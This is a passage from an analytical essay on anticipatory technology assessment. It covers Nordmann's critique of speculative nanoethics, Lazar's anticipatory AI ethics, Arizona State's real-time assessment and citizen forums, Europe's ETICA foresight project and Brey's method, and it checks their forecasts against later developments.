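This approach explains why an impossible or very distant machine could affect budgets, which a feasibility study would miss. But if a vision counts as effective both when people adopt it and when they reject it, it is hard to say what an ineffective one would look like. Lösch's account also lacks a comparison case, and companies might have invested in coatings just as quickly if Drexler had never written a book. Nor can regulators use the approach to decide whether to prepare for assemblers, which was what Joy's readers wanted to know.

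### How "if" becomes "then"

Nordmann thought that much of the ethical debate about nanotechnology should not have been taking place. He describes a kind of argument in which the speaker starts with a possibility and ends with a demand that treats it as a fact. For example, a speaker might say that if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare now for global abundance and a new kind of economy.

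His clearest example concerns ageing. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some enthusiasts go from this to claiming that anyone who doubts the research now is complicit in murder. They treat a remote possibility as grounds for a duty to support the research, without offering any evidence that the research will succeed.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, rather than asking for an ethics of life under water.

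His main objection is that ethical concern is scarce and speculation was using it up. He thought more attention should go to deep brain stimulation implants, which already altered patients' movements and moods, and to radio tags, new materials and the toxicity of nanoparticles. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in *The New Atlantis* in 2007, makes a similar complaint and points out that bioethics, the model for nanoethics, began with medical practices that already existed. That difference is real, but if assessors waited for the technology to exist, they would face the late half of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is hard to change.

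Nordmann wants assessors to ask "why should we accept this promise now?" instead of "what will the future bring?", and he recommends starting with vision assessment. As a practical test, he suggests that a scenario deserves scrutiny if it is used to justify research that somebody is currently funding. Like Liebert and Schmidt, he wants assessors to question the aims of the research without deciding whether it will succeed, though this could miss a danger that no funder intends.

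Later events have weakened some of Nordmann's own examples. In 2006 a workshop noted that paralysed patients could send 40 bits a minute to a computer, up from 2 in 2002, and suggested that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The implants decode attempted movements of the mouth and throat, so his distinction between movements and thoughts still holds. The workshop's forecast was too early, but it was much closer than he implied.

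Nordmann also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could safely assume it would not arrive. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible" and accused Bostrom of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom's conclusion only required the chance to be large enough to matter, and it now looks like sensible advice. Nordmann's reasons for doubting human-level AI were much the same as his reasons for doubting assemblers, and they gave no way to tell which of the two would make rapid progress.

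### Severe outcomes and exploratory philosophy

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, whether or not it is current or likely. If an outcome would be bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning favours preparing for it even if it is very unlikely. A rule against speculation would also leave scientists without guidance on where their research should go.

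Suppose, for illustration, that assemblers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people, and a new kind of particle has a 50% chance of killing 1,000. The expected deaths are 100,000 and 500, so Roache's reasoning seems to favour work on assemblers. The main weakness of this argument is that the benefit of the work also depends on how much it reduces the risk. If a year of study would cut the assembler risk by a thousandth or the particle risk by half, it would save 100 expected lives if spent on assemblers and 250 if spent on particles. In 2004 toxicologists could test particles, but nobody had an assembler to make safer.

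The calculation also depends heavily on a probability that nobody could estimate. If the chance of the assembler disaster is 1 in a billion, the expected number of deaths falls from 100,000 to one. Roache is right that low probability alone is no reason to ignore a danger, but her argument depends on being able to tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a billion chance, and vision assessment could offer only rough help with that.

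Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies, provided that someone examines how well founded its claims are. But he does not consider the result applied ethics, which needs reasonably reliable knowledge of consequences. He calls it explorative philosophy, and includes in it the study of what such visions mean and what they imply about human nature. Nordmann similarly thinks philosophers can learn from an imagined future as long as they do not believe in it.

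Grunwald's distinction helps readers decide how to use the work. An essay on what immortality would mean can be good philosophy but a poor basis for a research budget. However, the distinction does not help much with a technology that moves from one category to the other within a few years. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (Michelfelder, 2011) makes a stronger claim for speculation, drawing mostly on information technology. It argues that speculation can bring out values, questions and ways of framing a problem that people would otherwise miss.

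### Lazar's technological horizon

The same dispute has returned over AI. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change it. He thinks this is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold. He applies them to AI, and they can also be applied to the assembler:

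| Condition | The assembler in 2004 | AI in 2025, according to Lazar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress is rapid | Rapid in nanoscience generally, but not towards a replicator | Rapid, with no clear upper limit |
| Discoveries could soon reach wide use | Unknown, as there was no prototype | Often, because companies can update software that billions of people use |
| Outcomes could be very good or very bad | Yes, if the machine were possible | Yes |
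| People can influence the outcome beforehand | Little, apart from funding or stopping research | Yes, by changing the design of the systems |

The second condition is the most disputed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technologies usually spread slowly. Lazar agrees that some uses of AI will, but notes that by 2010 research on predicting which links people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months.

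Lazar asks ethicists to stay within a "technological horizon", the possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we now know about AI and society. He wants them to consider only plausible extensions of present systems, hold present institutions roughly fixed, and look for particular hazards and opportunities rather than predict how everything will turn out. For example, a few large platform companies dominate the digital economy, so AI agents that carry out tasks for users are likely to concentrate power further. Lazar wants people to notice this tendency early because better design or regulation could prevent further concentration.

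Lazar cites work on discrimination by machine-learning systems as a success for this method. Researchers showed early on that such systems would be biased if companies deployed them carelessly, and he credits these warnings with keeping the harm lower than many people had feared. The warnings may have been a self-defeating forecast. His examples show companies correcting particular products, but not how much harm there would otherwise have been.

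Lazar also rejects the charge that such work feeds hype, on the grounds that a conditional statement does not endorse its condition. This is too hasty, because Nordmann's complaint was that journalists and other readers drop the "if", and careful authors cannot prevent that. Lazar is more convincing when he argues that nobody can know in advance whether concern about one problem takes attention from another, because this is a question of fact. Nordmann offered examples of neglected topics but no measurements.

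### Does the horizon include transformative AI?

Lazar defines transformative AI as AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every sector of society and has unprecedented abilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He argues that it lies within his horizon for anticipatory ethics, although that horizon seems to exclude it by requiring abilities we can roughly foresee and a society that stays roughly the same. His closing test asks whether transformative AI will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives. If both answers are yes, he says, anticipatory ethics can deal with it.

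He answers yes to both. He sees a real chance of transformative AI within a decade, probably built by the companies that now lead the field and with an architecture broadly similar to that of current systems. He thinks it would likely resemble them about as much as DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model R1 resembles GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

That comparison also weakens Lazar's case. The two models share much of their architecture, but few people who studied GPT-2 in 2019 could have described what R1 would do. Lazar himself recalls that in 2022 many people thought real linguistic competence would require artificial general intelligence. He also recalls once seeing plausible limits on language models that reasoning models have since largely overcome. Researchers can start work now on systems with a similar architecture, but they cannot tell from the architecture what abilities to expect.

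The second question has a similar gap. The world may look familiar when transformative AI arrives but unfamiliar a few years later. If the technology arrives gradually, its earlier versions may change the world before transformative AI exists. Lazar partly concedes this when he says that, for transformative AI, holding the rest of society fixed would be riskier than letting it change.

His test therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. The start of the transition is within the horizon, including who controls the systems, which companies build them and what safeguards they need at launch, but the society that follows is mostly outside it. The work Lazar considers safest fits this division. He suggests taking a company's own vision of superintelligence and asking whether the company has explained how the public would keep democratic control. An assessor can do that today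 without knowing what the system will be able to do, and it is close to what Nordmann and Grunwald asked for.

### What happened to the assembler

In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported finding no evidence that self-replicating assemblers would be possible in the foreseeable future, and told regulators to concentrate on nearer-term concerns. More than 22 years later, nobody has built one, and the judgment has held up. It cannot be scored precisely, because "the foreseeable future" has no end date and the academies gave no probability.

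Joy's warning is harder to assess. No assembler has escaped, but his warning was hardly the reason. Governments imposed no moratorium, and the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to build an assembler. His claim that assemblers would be dangerous if they existed remains untested. Some people's expected dates for assemblers have not passed either, because the 20 to 50 years that Nordmann mentioned in 2007 will end between 2027 and 2057.

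The Royal Society report was more useful on nanoparticles. It advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous until more was known. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. The hazard varied greatly between materials.

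The assembler debate may even have helped draw attention to these particles. Coenen notes that the ETC Group, a campaign organisation active after Joy's essay, mainly warned about nanoparticles, and that Prince Charles's call in 2003 to examine nanotechnology's possible dangers prompted new research in Britain. The British government commissioned the Royal Society report that same summer, while newspapers were running many stories about grey goo. This counts against Nordmann's claim that speculation uses up concern for nearer problems, though no one can say how much attention the particles would have received without the debate.

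## Real-time assessment inside the US nanotechnology program

In 2002 nobody knew whether the promises or the fears about nanotechnology were closer to the truth. Guston and Sarewitz (2002) argued in *Real-time technology assessment* that sensible policy did not have to wait for the answer. They wanted social scientists to work inside research programs from the outset, so that their findings could change the research while it was under way.

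A 1947 government report by the economist John Steelman had already recommended that social scientists work beside natural scientists, so that many problems would never arise. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked at a distance from laboratories and usually studied a topic only when politicians asked. Later, the Human Genome Project paid for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, but kept it largely separate from decisions about the science.

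### Deciding without accurate predictions

In 2001 the US government was spending more than $400 million a year on nanotechnology and promising sweeping benefits, while Bill Joy was warning of disaster. Guston and Sarewitz thought both sides were too extreme and saw no need to find out which was right. People often prepare well for things they can't predict. Nobody knows far in advance where a hurricane will strike, but building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans reduce the damage. The Federal Reserve changes interest rates in small steps and watches the effects on the economy. This approach requires close monitoring and steps small enough to correct.

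These examples are easier cases than nanotechnology. Hurricanes recur, so engineers know how wind damages roofs, and a central bank can reverse a rate rise. Nobody could retrieve an artificial organism once it had begun to reproduce outdoors. The argument holds where mistakes show up early and are easy to undo, which Collingridge called corrigibility, but Guston and Sarewitz offer no test for telling beforehand whether a technology meets those conditions.

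Real-time technology assessment built on constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers and officials developed from the mid-1980s. To turn social concerns into design criteria, its practitioners map a technology and the people with a stake in it, test the technology early under controlled conditions to find unexpected effects, and bring innovators and the public together.

Guston and Sarewitz kept the mapping and the dialogue but dropped the trials, because they meant to start earlier, while scientists were still producing the basic knowledge. They relied on opinion polls, focus groups and scenarios instead. They also wanted to track how public knowledge and values changed over time, and to compare each new technology with historical cases. Dropping the trials removed a way to discover effects that nobody had imagined, since a focus group can only react to what someone has described.

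### The four parts of the method

The method begins with analogical case studies, in which researchers study how people responded to earlier technologies. One example in the paper is an artificial cell that lives on sunlight and might deliver drugs or clean up pollution. Assessors could compare it with medical implants and organ transplants, or with genetically modified organisms, where the public reacted differently to medical and agricultural uses. The choice affects whether they focus on the patient, as with implants, or on the environment, as with modified crops.

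Research program mapping establishes who is working on what. Assessors search publications by computer, interview scientists and ask them to correct the resulting maps. A 1995 survey of nanotechnology publications found a wide range of researchers but little exchange between them.

For communication and early warning, assessors analyse media coverage, study people's hopes and concerns, and repeat surveys to see how attitudes change. Guston and Sarewitz wanted to find "showstoppers" before a technology was developed. These methods mainly give early warning of public opposition, whereas OTA's founders had wanted early warning of harm. Opposition and harm can occur separately, because people may fear a harmless product or, as with leaded petrol, buy a harmful one for decades.

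The last part, technology assessment and choice, combines forecasts, expert opinion and scenarios with meetings between scientists and the public. The assessors then check whether the meetings changed anything.

### From scenario S to S′ and S″

Guston and Sarewitz describe this last part as a series of steps, using letters for the scenarios. Their example of artificial zeolites shows how the steps might work. Zeolites are crystals full of tiny pores, and chemists hoped to design pores that would trap particular pollutants. People could then release the crystals into dirty air to clean it. The details of the scenarios below are invented.

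1. The assessors and a laboratory write an initial scenario, S, in which a city releases the crystals over a smoggy district and the air improves.
2. The chemists discuss S with local people, who ask what happens to anyone who breathes the crystals in. Together they write S′, in which the crystals clump and fall to the ground within an hour, and S″, in which they stay inside filters on factory chimneys.
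3. The chemists talk to colleagues and reconsider their plans. They might test the crystals on lung cells before improving the pores, for instance.
4. Both groups record what they have learned and done, in interviews, diaries or online surveys.
5. The assessors compare the later research with the original plan and document any move from S towards S′ or S″.

Guston and Sarewitz called it a testable hypothesis that such talks would lead researchers to increase the benefits of their work and reduce its harms. The steps as written test this only weakly, because the chemists might have turned to lung safety anyway. If six of ten laboratories start safety tests after holding the talks, but five of ten similar laboratories start them without any talks, the talks may have made little difference. A move to S″ also shows only that the research changed direction, and somebody still has to find out whether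 the filters are safer.

The paper also predicted practical problems. Nanotechnology was already too large for a single assessment, so the paper recommended pilot projects. It also said the public was unlikely to turn up to discuss something so abstract, and suggested paying people to take part.

### The citizens' forum of 2008

The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, directed by Guston, put real-time assessment into practice. According to ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*, the National Science Foundation started the centre in 2005 with $6.2 million for five years and later renewed the funding. The first award was about $1.2 million a year, roughly 0.3% of what the government had spent on nanotechnology in 2001. In its fourth-year report, the centre listed databases of publications and patents, two national opinion polls and a poll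 of leading nanoscientists. It had also nearly finished an assessment of nanotechnology and the brain that combined several parts of the method.

Its largest public exercise was a forum in March 2008 on technologies that might enhance human abilities. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*, report that six universities from New Hampshire to California recruited 74 people through advertisements. The panellists read a 61-page briefing and met locally for a weekend. They then joined nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts, and met for a second weekend to agree on recommendations. Each panellist received $500. The briefing's fictional scenes, which scientists had checked for technical plausibility, included a brain chip that supplied information during sleep and a sewage system that tracked people by their DNA.

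All six groups doubted that existing regulation would be effective, and five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement. The panellists also answered questionnaires at the beginning and end:

| Panellists' view | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
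| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| No opinion on whether benefits or risks were greater | 55% | 3% |
| Benefits greater than risks, on the same question | 23% | 46% |
| Risks greater than benefits, on the same question | 6% | 28% |

The forum's organisers emphasised the fall from 82% to 66%, or about 12 people. But on the question that let people say they had no opinion, the share who thought the benefits were greater doubled. Many of the original 82% were probably guessing. The figures are better evidence that the panellists formed opinions than that they turned against the technology. The panellists also answered an average of 5.3 of six factual questions correctly at the end, up from 4.

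The panel was more liberal and more educated than the country as a whole. About 41% called themselves liberal, compared with 25% of Americans, and 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9%. Hamlett and colleagues compare the panellists' answers only with their own earlier ones, so nobody can separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of reading the briefing that the centre's researchers had written.

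The forum also covered only the public's half of the 2002 procedure, since it measured citizens' opinions but not whether any laboratory changed its plans. The panellists may have sensed this, because they ended the forum less confident that their views could affect political decisions than they had been at the start.

Citizen forums continued after this one. Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, count 40 later meetings with about 2,100 participants, run by a network that Arizona State researchers helped to found. Their subjects included asteroid defence and driverless cars. The network had planned five meetings on nuclear waste for the Department of Energy, but the project ended when a new president took office.

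### Social scientists in the laboratory

Better evidence about researchers' decisions comes from a related project at Arizona State, led by Erik Fisher with Guston as co-investigator. It placed social scientists and philosophers, many of them doctoral students, in laboratories working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. The project grew from a planned 20 studies to 30, in 13 countries. Each study was meant to last 12 weeks.

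Whenever a researcher reached a decision, the visitors' protocol was to ask what the researcher was trying to achieve, what the problem was, what the alternatives were and whom the work might affect. The visitors did not bring a list of ethical topics, and the researchers were free to ignore anything that came up. *Sociotechnical integration research* describes the intended change in three stages. At first social and ethical factors shape the work without anyone remarking on them, then the researchers notice them, and finally the researchers consider them when making decisions.

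Many scientists at first denied that they made decisions at all. Fisher and Guston (2012) report in *STIR* that the director of a genetics laboratory told the political scientist Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." After working through the questions, one of the researchers told her, "I guess this really is a decision!" Other scientists had feared that the visitors were there to enforce unhelpful ideas of ethics.

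In 93% of the studies, researchers came to see their work differently, and in 66% they adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research. Visitors could choose whether to follow the protocol, and the results differed sharply with that choice. Fisher's percentages imply these numbers:

| Use of the protocol to structure conversations | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in research practice |
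| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. Ten of the 30 studies recorded no change. If the protocol were irrelevant, the probability of all eight studies without it being among those ten would be about 1 in 130,000.

The visitors' freedom to choose is a bigger problem, because a friendly laboratory makes it easier to ask structured questions every week and may also be more willing to change. The protocol could also have helped visitors notice and write down small adjustments that others missed. The people recording the changes were also trying to encourage them, and the project's leader wrote the summary.

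It is also unclear how much the changes mattered outside the laboratory. In one of Fisher's examples, researchers found a new approach to a failed experiment, and in another they shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. These improvements are useful, and they are evidence against some scientists' expectation that ethics will slow them down, but they are not reductions in risk. The study gives good reason to think that regular questions can change what researchers do, but it provides little information about whether the resulting technologies are safer.

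### Nordmann's second objection

Guston and others came to describe this work as anticipatory governance. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2013) defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three elements are foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social science into research.

Alfred Nordmann, who had earlier criticised speculative ethics in "If and Then", objected to the foresight. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he argues that being prepared does not require knowing the future. He recalls physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it would hit a mark. Many of them released it directly above the mark and missed, even though they knew the law of inertia, which basketball players manage without.

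Nordmann accepts preparation for events in the world as we know it. Firefighters can train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant, and governments can act on rising sea levels, because present knowledge covers both. He rejects attempts to anticipate a world that radically new technology would create. He argues that people in that world would have different values, so judging their technology by our own values would be paternalistic. He also argues that imagining such worlds as possible futures gives planners the illusion that they can control history. He even objects to looking for a moment to intervene that is neither too early nor too late, because this treats the Collingridge dilemma as solvable. Assessors who focus on the future may also overlook present developments. He thinks they missed fracking, an old idea, because they expected the latest science to determine the future of energy.

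Guston had already defended speculation in 2013, warning that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann quotes the remark and answers that people can imagine better worlds and work towards them without treating them as possible futures. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña 2022) collects other researchers' replies to Nordmann. Simone van der Burg argued that people anticipate in order to reflect on a decision rather than make it blindly. Marianne Boenink said that carefully made scenarios emphasise how uncertain the future is. Cynthia Selin, who worked at the Arizona centre, complained that Nordmann had overlooked the many uses of the future that futures researchers study.

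In his reply, Urueña distinguishes four uses of anticipation: predicting the future, planning a strategy for it, exploring several possibilities, and examining the assumptions in other people's visions. He agrees that the kind Nordmann has in mind can create an illusion of control. But Nordmann approves of thought experiments and of interpreting visions critically, which Urueña also counts as anticipation, so they disagree partly about what the word means.

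The replies work well for the 2002 proposal, which explicitly calls perfect foresight an illusion, but less well for some of the centre's practice. The brain-chip scene in the forum's briefing described the product in the present tense, with a version number and a nine-month training course. Such detail can make an invention feel like a forecast, even when it is labelled as fiction. The published results cover the panellists' attitudes to the technologies but not how likely they thought the chip was, so they don't show whether the scene had this effect.

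Nordmann's boundary is also hard to find in practice. His example of a future beyond anticipation was a loss of privacy to mind-reading machines, which he said were not even in the making. The speech implants of 2023 make questions about private thought much less remote, though they do not read minds. Nordmann does accept real-time assessment that follows consequences as they become visible. Guston's claims are modest too. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* he allows that the approach may not be a complete solution and says it can help bend technology towards humane ends.

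### How much of the dilemma it removes

Real-time assessment helps mainly by letting assessors raise concerns while a technology is still easy to change. A laboratory can switch to a different material in an afternoon, before there is a factory to rebuild or customers to compensate. Acting on a concern at that stage takes little time or money, and does little damage if the concern proves mistaken.

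Real-time assessment helps less with ignorance. A resident or a toxicologist can ask about breathing in crystals because dust is a familiar hazard. But some effects appear only when millions of people use a product, as happened with the car, and conversations in a laboratory will not reveal them. To find them, assessors would have to follow the technology into companies and markets, where changing it becomes expensive again. A sociologist in a missile-defence laboratory in 1985 also could not have discovered which decoys the Soviet Union would use.

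The method also depends on conditions that its supporters cannot create alone. Laboratories have to let the assessors in, and the assessors need to understand the work. Conley learned to run genetics experiments, and another visitor, Christine Luk, took a graduate course in physics. The research also has to move slowly enough for the conversations to affect it. If an AI company replaced its main model every four months, a 12-week study would last about 70% of the time that a model was the newest version.

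Researchers must also be free to act on what they learn. Fisher's visitors left every decision to the laboratory. This protected scientific independence but could not help a junior researcher whose funder or employer wanted something else. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research finding that workplace culture stops engineers from acting on risks they already recognise. More reflection would help them little without a change in who can delay a project.

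### Attempts to use it in AI research

The most direct link between the Arizona work and AI is a doctoral thesis that Guston and Fisher supervised, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019). It reports on scenario planning and surveys of experts in 2017, and on simple models of competition between developers. It also covers OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Brundage helped list the model's possible beneficial and harmful uses to inform decisions about publishing it, and OpenAI released progressively larger versions during 2019. This assessment came early enough to affect a decision, though one about releasing a finished model rather than what to build. By Brundage's own account, the thesis did much less to include a wider public.

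Work inside AI laboratories has been less thorough. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a computer science laboratory that borrowed ethnography, the close observation of people at work, for its research on fairness. Ethnographers usually stay for a long time, but this laboratory spent several days on it, without formal training. Its professor presented this as a way to fit the method into ordinary research. A few days may be enough to learn what users complain about, but not to see researchers' decisions change, which took weeks in Fisher's project.

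In *Lessons from the Edges of Interdisciplinarity*, Carter, Stone-Jovicich and colleagues (2025) examined what helps and hinders social scientists and AI researchers who develop products together. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) set out a four-step process for AI practitioners: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. Their evaluation step corresponds to the part of the 2002 proposal that the citizens' forum left out, which was to check whether the exercise changed anything.

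The most recent call for the full approach, *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026), concerns groundbreaking technologies in general. It recommends, but does not test, giving humanities scholars and social scientists formal roles in research teams throughout a project, rather than seats on advisory boards. A trial in AI laboratories could randomly assign some teams to use Fisher's protocol, which would remove the main doubt about his figures.

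## AI technologies inferred from European funding documents

While the Arizona researchers were questioning scientists in their laboratories, a European project tried to identify future technologies by reading what governments and research institutes had written about their plans. The project was called ETICA, short for "Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications" (ICT means information and communication technology). The European Union funded it, and Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University in Britain coordinated it. It ran from April 2009 to May 2011, Stahl writes in *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*.

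ETICA looked for technologies likely to matter to society and the economy within 10 to 15 years. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, justifies this horizon on the grounds that a technology many people will use by then is probably in early research now, so anyone who studies current research has a reasonable chance of spotting it. This reasoning does not account for technologies that go from the laboratory to mass use in only a few years.

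### From documents to eleven technologies

The researchers read publications by governments and research funders to see which technologies politicians wanted, and publications by research institutions to see what scientists were working on. They valued this combination partly because the people behind these documents had the power to carry out their visions. But scientists also write proposals to suit funders, so finding the same technology in both kinds of publication was weaker evidence than it seemed.

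The team sorted its findings with a coding grid, which Stahl and Flick describe in *ETICA Workshop on Computer Ethics*. It classed each entry as a technology, an example of its application, or an artefact, meaning a particular device or system. For instance, the future internet was a technology, the internet of things an application and a wireless sensor network an artefact. The researchers also recorded each entry's capabilities, constraints, social impacts and critical issues. Their examples of artefacts included "self-aware systems", which the EU asked researchers to build about ten years later.

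The grid produced far too many entries to analyse one by one, so the team merged them into broad technologies. It checked the result with focus groups of users, a survey of people leading technology projects and a list compiled from other studies of the future. Eleven technologies remained:

- affective computing, which detects or imitates emotions
- ambient intelligence, meaning surroundings that sense people and respond to them
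- artificial intelligence
- bioelectronics
- cloud computing
- the future internet
- human-machine symbiosis
- neuroelectronics, which connects devices to the nervous system
- quantum computing
- robotics
- virtual and augmented reality

Next, a group at Delft University of Technology searched the computer ethics literature for ethical issues, using software to find which terms appeared close together and then reading the relevant articles. The group counted something as an ethical issue if published authors had presented it as one, rather than applying an ethical theory of its own. This avoided a dispute between rival theories, but it limited the results to what ethicists had already written about. The group found a great deal on AI and robotics and almost nothing on quantum computing or bioelectronics. A short list of issues could therefore mean either that a technology was fairly harmless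 or that few ethicists had looked at it.

Finally, four teams evaluated the technologies from the viewpoints of technology assessment, the EU's official ethics, gender studies and law. The ethics team compared each technology with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the opinions of official ethics committees. It rated the likelihood of ethical issues as very high for ambient intelligence, human-machine symbiosis, neuroelectronics and robotics, and one level lower for AI. The legal team found that EU lawmakers had given the technologies very little attention. A "very high" rating referred to the chance of a conflict with official values, not to how much harm would follow, so none of this amounted to a risk estimate.

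### How ETICA's expectations turned out

The longest version of the project's horizon, fifteen years after the project ended, passed in May 2026. CORDIS also gives the horizon as about ten years, which would have ended in 2021. The researchers stated no probabilities, so their expectations can't be given a Brier score, but they were clear enough to check.

They were right to list AI. They also used it as their example of hype, because the field had already been through two "winters", when exaggerated promises failed and support dried up. But they argued that hype can distract people from a technology's "promising core", which is a fair description of what happened to AI. They did not foresee language models, and studying the research of 2010 could not have revealed them, because the transformer, the design behind these models, appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT followed five years later.

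ETICA's clearest mistake was about cloud computing. It doubted the technology's "true importance" and wondered whether it would remain restricted to certain applications or types of users, since the concept repackaged ideas that were several years old. The ideas were indeed old, but by 2023 about 45% of EU businesses with at least ten employees were paying for cloud services, and most people who use chatbots now do so through the cloud. Amazon had been renting out computing power since 2006, so there was some evidence at the time, but it came from a company's sales rather than a research plan.

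ETICA expected quantum computing to arrive after its time horizon, and this forecast has held up well. In October 2023 the EU was still starting eight projects, worth €31 million, on alternative ways to process and store quantum information, according to the European Innovation Council's *Awareness inside*. ETICA also warned that quantum computers might break existing encryption, and in August 2024 the US standards agency published its first encryption standards designed to withstand them. The warning was conditional on quantum computers being developed, but people had good reason to act on it before the technology was ready.

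Stahl and Flick summarise the harms that ETICA named for eight of the technologies, not including AI. ETICA was right about several of these harms, although it was wrong about how far cloud computing would spread. For affective computing, it warned of manipulation, large databases of people's emotions, and users who expect too much of a machine that seems to understand how they feel. The last is a common problem with chatbots. Since February 2025 the EU has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. ETICA also warned that the future internet would use more energy, that robots would take jobs, and that cloud customers would find it hard to leave their provider.

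None of the eight lists mentions convincing fake text, images or voices. They also leave out discrimination by software that sorts job applicants or borrowers, and the danger that a fault at one cloud company could stop thousands of businesses at once. Fake images were probably left out because no program could yet make good ones from a written request, so ethicists had written little about them. The other two omissions are harder to excuse, because lenders already used automated credit scoring and large computer systems already failed.

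### The lists from the workshop

In August 2010 ETICA held a workshop at a summer school in Helsingborg, Sweden, to see whether other people would find the same problems. The participants read ETICA's descriptions of the technologies and discussed the ethical issues they saw. Stahl and Flick compare their answers with the project's own analysis:

| Technology | On both lists | Workshop only | ETICA only |
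| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroelectronics | Informed consent | Torture | Blame for "criminal thoughts" |
| Affective computing | Privacy | Cheating in online games | Unrealistic expectations of machines |
| Robotics | Responsibility for a robot's actions | Killing by remote control | Lost jobs |
| Cloud computing | Difficulty of changing provider | Data that users cannot delete | Monopolies |
| Future internet | Effects on users' trust or independence | Patients missed by automatic monitoring | Energy use |

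The workshop participants focused on particular uses, such as military robots, while ETICA started from the general features of each technology. This helps explain why the workshop more often identified harms to specific people and ETICA more often identified effects on the whole economy.

The workshop provides little evidence about what the public would worry about, though Stahl and Flick considered it a success because ETICA's analysis was compatible with what "educated lay people" would see. The project had invited master's and doctoral students who worked on future technologies, ethics or privacy, and the paper introduces them as people with relevant expertise. The descriptions they read had a standard heading for critical issues, so the two lists were not independent. Privacy was also the theme of the summer school. The differences in the table do suggest, however, that an assessor who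 starts from uses will find harms that general analysis misses.

### Brey's three levels

The philosopher Philip Brey considered ETICA possibly the most elaborate and promising method of its kind. But in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (2012), he doubted that it studied the future, because most of the texts it drew ethical issues from were not futures research. Someone writing about the ethics of robots may have no idea which robots people will be using in ten years. He also complained that ETICA often stopped at general features and described too few devices and uses.

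His own method, anticipatory technology ethics, examines a technology at three levels. His main example is ambient intelligence:

| Level | What the assessor examines | Example of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Features shared by nearly all versions | The sensors are hard to see, so people may not know that they are there |
| Artefact | A type of device or procedure | A device that recognises emotions threatens privacy wherever people use it |
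| Application | A device used for a certain purpose or by certain people | A device asks for consent to its decisions, but its user is a young child |

Brey would ask engineers about the technology itself, but for devices and uses he would start with existing forecasts and then consult engineers, forecasters, historians, sociologists and marketing experts. He accepts policy documents and even science fiction as sources of ideas, as long as someone then checks whether the ideas are plausible.

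The assessor then compares each description with a checklist of harms, rights, questions of justice and contributions to well-being. This requires turning broad values into conditions that somebody can check. For example, if privacy means that people can control access to information about themselves, the assessor asks whether the planned system would let them keep that control. In a second stage, the assessor considers how serious each problem is, how likely it is to become significant and whether solving it would harm something else of value. The results can go to designers or policymakers.

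Brey's method deals with ETICA's vagueness but takes much more work. For example, five devices in six settings with four types of user make 120 cases, and checking 20 values in each means answering 2,400 questions. Brey admits that a complete forecast is an ideal, and that time and money will limit how much can be done. The method also depends on forecasts of devices and uses, so the Collingridge dilemma still applies. A checklist can also leave out something important. Brey's example is the proposal that advanced robots should have rights, which most checklists, including his, do not cover. He therefore recommends searching the literature as well.

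### The search for artificial awareness

In June 2021 the European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds ambitious research for the EU, invited proposals for machines with awareness. Its call, *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, acknowledged that most researchers thought no truly aware artificial system existed. The EIC expected awareness to make complex systems more resilient and adaptable. The call also mentioned an argument that people will not trust robots or chatbots as partners unless they can attribute some awareness to them.

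Applicants had until 27 October 2021 to propose a concept of awareness that could apply to machines, with some way to recognise or measure it. They also had to propose a prototype or proof of principle showing that awareness made a real difference, and an approach to "awareness engineering", including its ethical and regulatory requirements.

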